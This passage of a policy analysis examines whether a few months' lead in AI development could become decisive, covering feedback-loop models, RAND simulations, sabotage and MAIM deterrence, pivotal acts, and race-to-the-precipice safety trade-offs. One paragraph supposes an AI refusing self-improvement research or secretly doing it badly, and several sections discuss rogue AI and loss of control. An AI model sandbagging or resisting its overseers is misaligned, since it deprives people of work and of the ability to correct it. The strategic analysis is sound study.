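| Months before *T* | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
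| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |

The follower is four months behind in every row, but the rows differ in how much the leader can do during those four months that its rival cannot.

No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must fail before *T*. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, because the time for each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. A company that always needs a few weeks to train and test a new model could not keep growing this way.

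The ratio can still rise a long way without growth becoming infinite, though it stops rising when growth stops speeding up. If the doubling time falls from four months to two and stays there, a four-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 4 instead of 2. If it falls to one month, the factor is 16.

A lead also widens if the follower progresses more slowly. Suppose the leader needs 12 months to get from its present system to superintelligence, and a follower with fewer chips needs 24 months to make the same progress. If the follower starts 4 months behind, it finishes 16 months behind. This would happen even if growth were only exponential.

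Copying narrows the lead. If the follower stole the leader's system one month before *T*, the ratio would immediately drop from 5 to 1. Shared discoveries also narrow the lead, but more gradually.

### What could stop the acceleration

Fixed computing power is the most obvious obstacle. AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. If experiments limit progress, a thousand extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

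AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two steps, each of which takes half the computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one step, the total only halves, and further progress depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. A leader might pull far ahead during a spurt, but a follower four months behind could go through the same spurt and catch up while the leader was stalled.

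Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In an extreme version of the model, better algorithms eventually add nothing until the company gets more computing power. This would slow everyone down, especially actors with few chips. That is a reason to doubt that there will be an explosion, and to expect the United States to gain more than China if there is one.

The acceleration might be narrow as well. Computers can easily check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI may improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at everything else. The leader would then have a large advantage only in those fields, which might not be enough for a pivotal act.

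In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) thinks self-improvement is substantially less likely than people believe. Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Even if Salib is right about what AI systems would choose, a company could still order its AI to do the research, so the argument matters most if the AI can refuse or secretly do the work badly.

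### The RAND model of economic advantage

The feedback can also run through the whole economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models a leading bloc and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its advantage reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. This differs from a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), because a much richer bloc may still be unable to force others to obey.

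The model follows three gaps between the blocs:

- technology, or how good each bloc's AI is
- deployment, or how widely its economy uses AI
- accumulated hardware, such as chips and data centres, with a further gap in other capital when investment adjusts slowly

Better technology encourages wider use, which produces experience and data that improve the technology further. Wider use also brings in extra income, which pays for more hardware and allows still wider use. But imitation and the spread of technology help the follower catch up.

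If hardware is plentiful, two equations describe what happens after the leader's initial head start has ended:

*change in technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap*

*change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap*

Each λ term describes how one gap would change by itself, and a negative λ means that the gap tends to close. The term *β* measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and *ρ* measures how much the use of AI increases as AI gets better. The blocs converge if *λₓ* + *λ_z* is negative and *λₓ* × *λ_z* is greater than *β* × *ρ*.

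In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both λ terms are −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The λ terms, which close the gap, multiply to 0.0625, while *β* and *ρ*, which widen it, multiply to 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another, both λ terms are −0.2, and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. The products are 0.04 and 0.81, so the blocs move apart even though neither gap would grow by itself. A leader can therefore pull away without an intelligence explosion.

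If *λₓ* is positive, better AI directly speeds up the leader's AI research relative to the follower's. The technology gap then grows even if the leader learns nothing from deployment. When hardware is scarce, the blocs can also diverge because the leader reinvests its higher income in chips faster than the follower can.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months and counted how often the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

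| Head start | Runs in which the blocs converge | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% to 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% to 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20% to 21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20% to 22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly changed whether the blocs diverged, but it made extreme divergence more common. Even three months was often enough.

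These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew each uncertain quantity evenly from a wide range. The range for *λₓ* runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60% of the runs assumed a self-reinforcing technology gap. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. By a rough calculation, a 100-fold gap appeared in nearly 80% of them and in only about 5% of the others.

The top of the range comes from work for Forethought by Eth and Davidson, who estimate that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can. If the leader kept less, the top of the range would be lower, and nobody has measured how much a leader would keep.

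The simulations also cover a much longer period than a pivotal act would. When research was self-reinforcing, the 100-fold gap took about 10 years on average to appear. The model assumes that AI can completely replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it. The simulations may help explain how a lead could last, but they don't show that a leader could stop a rival four months behind from building a dangerous AI.

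### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the mathematics of accelerating growth to national economies. AGI would let a country use its output to build computers and robots, whose labour would then produce more output. If larger economies then grew faster, the country with the largest could end up with more than 99% of the world's production without attacking anyone.

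Trade makes this harder because the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc would first need more than half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a comparable change would give the United States about 70% of world output. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

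Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and foreign factories would then build many of the new machines. To stop this, the US government would have to give up a lot of income and control what its companies sold. Forethought tentatively thinks the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

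A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to become easier to keep once AI systems do all the research, because no human employees will know the important methods and foreign spies will have nobody to recruit. A company that had not yet automated its research would not have this protection. The commenter thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough, and one of months "maybe", if other countries did not attack or impose a very strong embargo.

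Forethought also asks whether a single company could do it. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before the monopoly ended. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and its monopoly lasted nine months, doubling its capital every month would bring it to $512 trillion, enough to pass that total.

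Forethought had estimated that capital would double about once a year after AGI, which would turn $1 trillion into only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. Forethought later added to the article that faster doubling is more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software comes first. It still considers the outcome unlikely, though possible.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough test of their condition with data from 2024 to 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and rewrote the condition as:

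*return on research × extra research effort per index point × index points per gain in algorithms > 1*

One estimate is that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled. Efficiency has therefore grown in proportion to effort, a return of 1. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 index points, so for progress to accelerate by itself, one extra point has to raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

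To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Engineers at Anthropic had said in a survey that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no benefit, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold increase in productivity.

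Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity. They also mention a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points works out to only about 4% a point.

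But the threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. One of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the estimate of 9% would exceed it. If research effort has recently grown faster, the threshold would be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that the older figures may be out of date.

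The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to rise as AI takes over more of the work. *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham 2026), a short note on the findings by two of the same researchers, says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The calculation makes it less likely that one has begun, but it is weak evidence about 2027 or 2028.

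Much of the other evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Neither figure shows that Anthropic's research is eight times as fast, because AI may write longer programs than people would, and engineers still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

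Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. This comparison is closer to testing the ability that matters, because choosing experiments well saves scarce computing power, but Anthropic was evaluating its own model.

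Outside observers have been more cautious. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Those forecasts are more than a year old, and Jack Clark of Anthropic was far more confident in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

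### Could a few months become decisive?

Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill could open a large gap in power if progress accelerated. Such a gap would be most useful for an act that needs mainly software, such as disabling a rival's computers.

The leader would also have to keep improving its AI to preserve its advantage. One leader in the table is five times as capable as its follower one month before *T*. If it stops improving its AI for three months to make it safe, the follower's capability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the leader is only twice as capable when it resumes. After four months, the two are level. The earlier worked example allowed nine months for safety work, more than twice as long.

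A leader a few months ahead might therefore have to continue through the most dangerous stage of development to gain the power to override its rivals. It could then stop the follower with an AI it did not yet trust, or give up its advantage while it made the AI safe.

On the evidence from 2026, the feedback from AI speeding up AI research is probably too weak to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage. It could become strong enough later if AI took over most of the research and the leader had far more computing power than its rivals and kept its discoveries secret. The extra computing power would be especially valuable because it could also increase the number of months by which the leader is ahead, giving it some time to stop.

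## Would rivals let the leader finish?

A rival can stop the leader without catching up. If it expects the leader to gain the power to override it, it may prefer to sabotage the leader's project, or even go to war, while it still can. How long the leader has may depend less on how fast its rivals' AI improves than on when they notice what the leader is doing and how much that frightens them.

### Why a visible lead invites interference

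A state makes a preventive attack to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict, or to remove a threat altogether. Karl Mueller of RAND argues that this is the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The attacker might use sabotage or cyberattacks instead of bombs. States have used or considered nearly all the possible methods against other countries' nuclear programmes.

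A simple calculation shows when a rival would gain by interfering. Let *q* be the chance, in the rival's opinion, that the leader will dominate or destroy it if nobody intervenes. Let *s* be the chance that interference would prevent this, and *c* the expected cost of interfering, as a share of what the rival would lose under the leader's domination. On average, waiting costs the rival *q*, and interfering costs *q*(1 − *s*) + *c*. The rival does better by interfering if:

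*q × s > c*

Suppose covert sabotage has a 40% chance of working, and its expected harm to the rival is 5% of what the rival would lose in a disaster. The rival should try it once it thinks the chance of disaster is above 12.5%. A missile attack might have a 60% chance of working but an expected harm of 50%, because it could start a war, so the rival would have to think the chance of disaster was above 83%. These figures are invented, but they show why a rival might try sabotage long before it considered a missile attack.

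The rival acts on its own estimates of these quantities, which may be badly wrong. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more for stability than how close anyone is to building it. In another chapter of the collection, James Fearon argues that a country with well-protected nuclear forces would stay secure even if a rival got AGI first, so it would have less reason to take extreme measures. That security would reduce the danger of a preventive attack only if the country's leaders agreed with him.

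The leader may also soon use its AI to strengthen its defences, which would make interference less likely to work. A rival therefore has a reason to act early, when it knows least about what the leader is building.

Mueller adds that a state that already had AGI might attack others to preserve its advantage. A pivotal act that disabled every other AI project would look like such an attack to the countries that owned those projects. If they learned of the plan, they would have to decide whether to strike first.

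### What a rival can do

A rival that sees the leader pulling ahead can give in, bargain, try to catch up, sabotage the project or attack it openly.

| Response | Effect on the time available |
|---|---|
| Give in | The deadline moves back to when the next uncooperative rival could interfere |
| Bargain | The deadline moves back while the bargain lasts, but the leader may have to slow down or share its technology |
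| Catch up | The deadline comes sooner if the rival spends more, copies the leader's methods or steals its model weights |
| Sabotage | The leader has to repeat some of its work while the rival carries on |
| Attack | The leader may lose the project, or have to finish it during a war |

China might let the United States lead for a while because it expected to benefit. Mueller suggests that China's leaders could choose to be "fast followers", letting the Americans reach AGI first, copying the results through espionage and then using the technology better. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company. A fast follower wants the leader to keep going, but a pivotal act would end the competition before the follower could benefit. China might therefore stop tolerating the American lead as soon as it discovered the plan.

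Bargaining is hard because the leader has to make promises about what it will do once it is much stronger. For example, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. The leader could offer inspections or a share of its technology, but either might reduce its lead.

A rival can use sabotage to defeat the leader without improving its own AI. Suppose the leader needs 13 months, as in the earlier worked example, and is 15 months ahead. If sabotage destroys three months of its work, the leader will need 16 months, one month more than its lead.

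Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing its models. How long the leader has to finish may therefore depend on a country that is years behind in AI. Even if the leader made a deal with the runner-up, it would still have to worry about every other hostile country able to attack it.

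### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence in which states expect their rivals to sabotage any AI project that might let its owner dominate them. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), and the name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack.

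If one country tries to build superintelligence before everyone else, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project. They may die along with that country if it loses control of the AI, and if it keeps control, it may be able to do what it likes to them. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could stop the project fairly easily.

The largest data centres are hard to hide or defend. Putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction. A country that understood this would expect to lose its project before finishing it, and so should not start.

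Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses:

1. spying on the project
2. covert sabotage, including theft of its model weights
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want each country to explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections, and agreeing not to fortify AI projects against sabotage. The last recommendation follows the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each could still retaliate.

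Hendrycks and colleagues use this argument against proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence and gain lasting dominance. They expect such a project to lead to severe escalation. It would be based on the assumption that China would wait quietly for the result.

If they are right, a longer lead is much less useful than it seems. A leader 13 months ahead could lose its data centres as easily as one 4 months ahead, and might alarm its rivals more. The leader would have only until a rival decided the project was dangerous, however advanced the rival's own AI was.

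Historical precedents give only moderate support to the idea that rivals would sabotage the leader's AI project. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A country that sabotaged American or Chinese AI would take a much greater risk.

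### Could rivals recognise the danger in time?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, which everybody recognises as an attack. AI improves in small steps, so a rival may never find the one that justifies sabotage. Developers might also spread their computing across many sites or hide it. Even if they worked openly, outsiders might not be able to tell how dangerous their AI was.

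Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are doing. A developer could use the same data centre to serve customers and to prepare a pivotal act. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing a country's military and commercial secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine the code and report only whether it broke the rules, but they call the idea speculative.

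Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line that would be grounds for sabotage by rivals. The line is an "intelligence recursion", a stage at which a large number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it lasts months or years. If the recursion turned out to be too fast, countries could agree on an earlier red line.

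They also argue that a deterrent can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious, whereas AI is taking over research gradually and inside private companies. A rival could easily be months wrong about when the research became fully automated.

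This red line would also forbid handing research over to AI, as the company does in Greenblatt and Larsen's plan, which is the most promising way to shorten the safety work. A rival watching from outside would see what Hendrycks and Khoja want it to sabotage, and would have to trust the company's claim that the AI was working on safety.

A slow, careful leader may also face suspicion for longer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which countries are unsure of one another's abilities and intentions, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed encourages developers to neglect safety and security. If both are partly right, nine months of safety work would reduce the risk of an accident but also give frightened rivals more time to misjudge the leader.

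### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could destroy the other's AI industry. Each would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland, which he thinks neither could do without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or move its work elsewhere.

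Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful country to block them for months or years. Security at most AI companies is also poor, and improving it would take money and effort away from research. Their argument applies more strongly to a leader with a deadline than to a whole industry. A rival might have to attack hundreds of sites to stop AI permanently, but it could spoil a 13-month plan by delaying it a few months.

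Any attacker would have to consider how the leader might respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. This would make *c* very large in the earlier calculation. If nuclear war would be as bad for China as domination, and an attack had a 40% chance of preventing domination that was otherwise 50% likely, the attack would be worthwhile only if it created less than a 20% chance of nuclear war.

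Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, identify a further weakness. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it. If sabotage would leave it no worse off than giving up, the country may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that kept going would also have to pay for expensive protection and face further escalation. It would also reveal its hostile intentions, making stronger measures easier to justify. They do not believe a government that expected all this would keep going.

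A leader might also hope to finish before anyone could react. Mazarr argues that the first side to reach superintelligence would be able to block an attack by the other, so the threat of attack might make the leader hurry. The leader could finish a month earlier by cutting a month of safety work. The threat would then make loss of control more likely, which is one of the outcomes Hendrycks and colleagues want it to prevent.

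According to Mazarr, the worst result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's projects almost to the point of paranoia and ready to start a war on doubtful evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this describes any race to superintelligence, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make it less dangerous. They are right that countries would spy on one another and prepare sabotage even without a doctrine. But a doctrine of early sabotage could still make a mistaken attack more likely.

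AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend mainly on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja agree and think this helps their case. The saboteur acts before the leader finishes, so the threat works even if nobody can later prove who was responsible. Covert sabotage is the most believable threat on the escalation ladder because the saboteur has least to lose by carrying it out. Threats of missile strikes between nuclear-armed countries are much less believable.

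This combination is especially awkward for a pivotal act, because the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined leader from trying, but actual sabotage may still make the act late.

The evidence so far does not suggest that either country is about to attack. Mazarr says most reports on official thinking in China describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely is as important as having the best model. IAPS expects China to fear losing its power only if the gap in capabilities becomes large, not because the United States reaches a milestone a week earlier. Both judgements could change quickly if AI began to improve much faster, since a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger gap.

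### How a leader might avoid interference

Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack. The leader can make an attack less likely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive.

The leader could reduce *s*, the chance that interference works, by fortifying its data centres, spreading them out and keeping spare capacity. This would take time. A rival might also see it as a sign that the leader was preparing to dominate everyone, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such measures. Mazarr recommends them because he thinks countries are calmer when they know their AI industries could survive an attack.

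The leader can raise *c* by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney say the United States could promise massive retaliation, harden its projects and conceal their progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated system of mutual sabotage, and it would leave open the possibility of a decisive American victory. The threat would be weakest against covert sabotage, since the leader might not know whom to punish, or even that anyone had interfered.

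Reassurance lowers *q*, the rival's fear of disaster. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to show restraint in how they use new capabilities. He also wants better intelligence, continued investment in AI and much more resilient societies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

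These policies might prevent a war, but they are hard to combine with a pivotal act against unwilling rivals. A government cannot honestly promise to leave Chinese AI projects alone while it plans to disable them. Making both countries resilient enough to survive an attack would also make it harder for the leader to shut its rivals down. Reassurance works best when the pivotal act is an agreement that the rivals would join.

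### When others learn of the plan

Critch argues that the intention to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before the act itself. If other laboratories learn that one of them plans to burn all the world's GPUs, they will fear that it is about to do something drastic and destroy the world by mistake. They may become more desperate to carry out their own version first, which would shorten the lead that the plan depends on.

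The plan could also damage the laboratory from within. It would need employees willing to violate other companies' property rights and other countries' borders for what they believed was the greater good. Their chief executive might start to wonder whether one of them would leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Critch thinks such side effects might outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent it. In 2022 he was glad that no successful AGI laboratory seemed to be planning a pivotal act on its own.

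A laboratory could keep its plan secret, but it would still have to find people willing to take part. If one laboratory's plan became known, rivals would have reason to suspect that other laboratories had similar plans.

Giving up the plan might not reassure governments either. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to respond to what a rival could do with superintelligence, whatever the rival says about its intentions. Critch's argument is therefore stronger for competing companies than for hostile governments, which may feel threatened by any large lead. Companies can learn a lot about one another's plans and would probably respond by hurrying.

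Whether rivals would interfere also depends on the act. They would have an obvious reason to stop a plan to destroy their chips. A plan to run human researchers at high speed would take nothing from anyone, although rivals might still fear what the researchers would do next.

### A process shared among many institutions

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become much more secure and a worldwide network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in their own territories.

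Critch thinks the process would cause less alarm and would change the world a piece at a time. The institutions would also not have to recruit people comfortable with drastic attacks on outsiders. He assumes for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough to protect humanity.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal seemed less frightening only because Critch had left out the frightening parts. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether the plan involved killing political leaders who opposed it. Until Critch gave more detail, nobody could judge whether his proposal was gentler than burning GPUs.

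Other commenters raised practical problems. One thought a device that produced a strong enough pulse without a nuclear explosion would be much like a missile, so a false alarm could lead to an attack on a data centre with no rogue AI. If the suspected AI were in China or Russia, the system might have to fire into a nuclear-armed country. Another thought any system able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be so complicated that the AI could hack it. A third replied that engineers can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack, but only by keeping them simple and limiting what they can receive from outside.

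Yudkowsky's questions show that an outcome can require force no matter how many institutions help bring it about, but they do not refute Critch's claim about fear. A Chinese government that controlled the devices on its own territory would have much less to fear from the system than one facing devices under American control. Sharing the work would make the process safer for the countries that joined, but not for any that refused.

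Time is a more serious problem for Critch's shared process. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines stopping Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world, only for an open-source group to do it a year later. A shared process would have to cover everyone capable of building a dangerous AI before the first of them did so. If the nearest uncooperative developer were 4 months behind, governments would have little chance of negotiating and installing a worldwide system in time. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest once someone has a dangerous AI. The shared process would be much more practical if governments started years before that.

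### When any one actor can decide for everyone

Several actors might be able to carry out a pivotal act at about the same time. If each can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, even when the others think the act is a mistake. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and five laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

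*1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%*

With ten laboratories, the risk is 65%. None of them has to be reckless for this to happen. The risk would be lower if the laboratories tended to make the same mistakes, because five laboratories that always agreed would be no more dangerous than one.

The curse could also cut short the safety work. If five laboratories with equally good systems estimate that they need 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 months to make them safe, the first will be ready to act after 3 months, when the others still think it is too early. Even laboratories that agreed about the facts might disagree about how much risk to accept. Few people would accept as high a risk as Yudkowsky would, and he would accept it only because he expects everyone to die otherwise.

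Saboteurs face the same problem, except that the most frightened actor decides whether there is an attack. If five countries could attack a harmless AI project, and each had a 10% chance of mistaking it for a bid for dominance, the chance that at least one attacked would again be 41%. A false alarm becomes more likely as more countries follow the logic of MAIM.

If a majority of the five laboratories had to approve the harmful act, the chance of it going ahead would fall from 41% to less than 1%. If each laboratory had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good act, a majority rule would be unlikely to block it, but requiring all five to agree would block it 41% of the time.

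A leader with a long lead avoids the curse in one sense, since nobody else can carry out the act yet. But it still has nobody to correct its mistakes unless it consults others. Consulting them would reveal the plan, and a rival that voted against the plan might also try to stop it.

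## Does a larger lead make the leader more careful?

In the simplest models of an AI race, a larger lead makes the leader more careful, because the leader can do more safety work and still finish first. But a rival that is falling behind may take greater risks to win, so a larger lead does not always make the whole race safer.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, proposed the model that most later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is:

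*score = c − s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A weaker team can win by being less careful. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.7. The chance of disaster is then 50% instead of 10%.

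Every team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the winner's advantage, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. The value of *e* ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

### Why the leader's safety depends on its lead

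Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to it on average, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Or it can get the higher score and win by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is worth almost *s* − *D*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake it. It can therefore raise its safety until the follower's two options are equally good:

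*s − D = (1 − e) × s*

*s = D ÷ e*

The leader's safety level is *D*/*e*, and the follower's is *D* lower, at *D*(1 − *e*)/*e*. The leader has no reason to be less safe, since it already wins at *D*/*e*. If it were safer, the follower would overtake it with a more dangerous AI. Once the lead *D* is at least *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

| Lead (*D*) | Winner's advantage (*e*) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
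|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0% |

Halving the winner's advantage improves the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead does. A leader might therefore reduce the danger by promising to share the benefits of winning, if its rival believed the promise.

### From the model to months

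In the model, giving up all safety is worth one unit of capability. The earlier worked example allowed 9 months for safety work, so one unit would correspond to a lead of 9 months. If *e* is 0.8, the leader needs a lead of 7.2 months to make its AI completely safe.

This is less than 9 months because the follower also fears a disaster. To overtake a leader 7.2 months ahead, the follower would have to finish after only 1.8 months of safety work. Its AI would then have an 80% chance of causing a disaster, so the follower would do just as well to let the leader win safely.

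Armstrong and colleagues end the race when the winner builds its AI, so they allow no time for a pivotal act. In the worked example, preparing the act and carrying it out took another 4 months. A simple extension of the model gives:

*required lead = time to prepare and carry out the act + e × time for safety work*

The leader would need 7.6 months if *e* were 0.4, 11.2 months if *e* were 0.8, and the full 13 months if *e* were 1.

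These savings depend on the follower understanding the danger. A government that thought its AI was safe anyway would skip the safety work, and the leader would again need 13 months. The same is true of a rival that would rather see a disaster than let the leader win, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

The model also leaves out sabotage and theft, and it assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A leader that overestimated its own safety level could cause a disaster no matter how large its lead was.

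### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum *µ* equally likely. When *µ* is high, differences in capability usually matter more than differences in caution. With a winner's advantage of 0.8, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2 | 2 teams, *µ* = 10 | 5 teams, *µ* = 10 |
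|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 27% | 60% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Everyone's capability | 35% | 60% | 7.8% | 18% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger. When everyone's capability is public, they do so by shrinking the lead. The average gap between the best two teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. When *µ* is 2, the gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore think that encouraging teams to merge is usually the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

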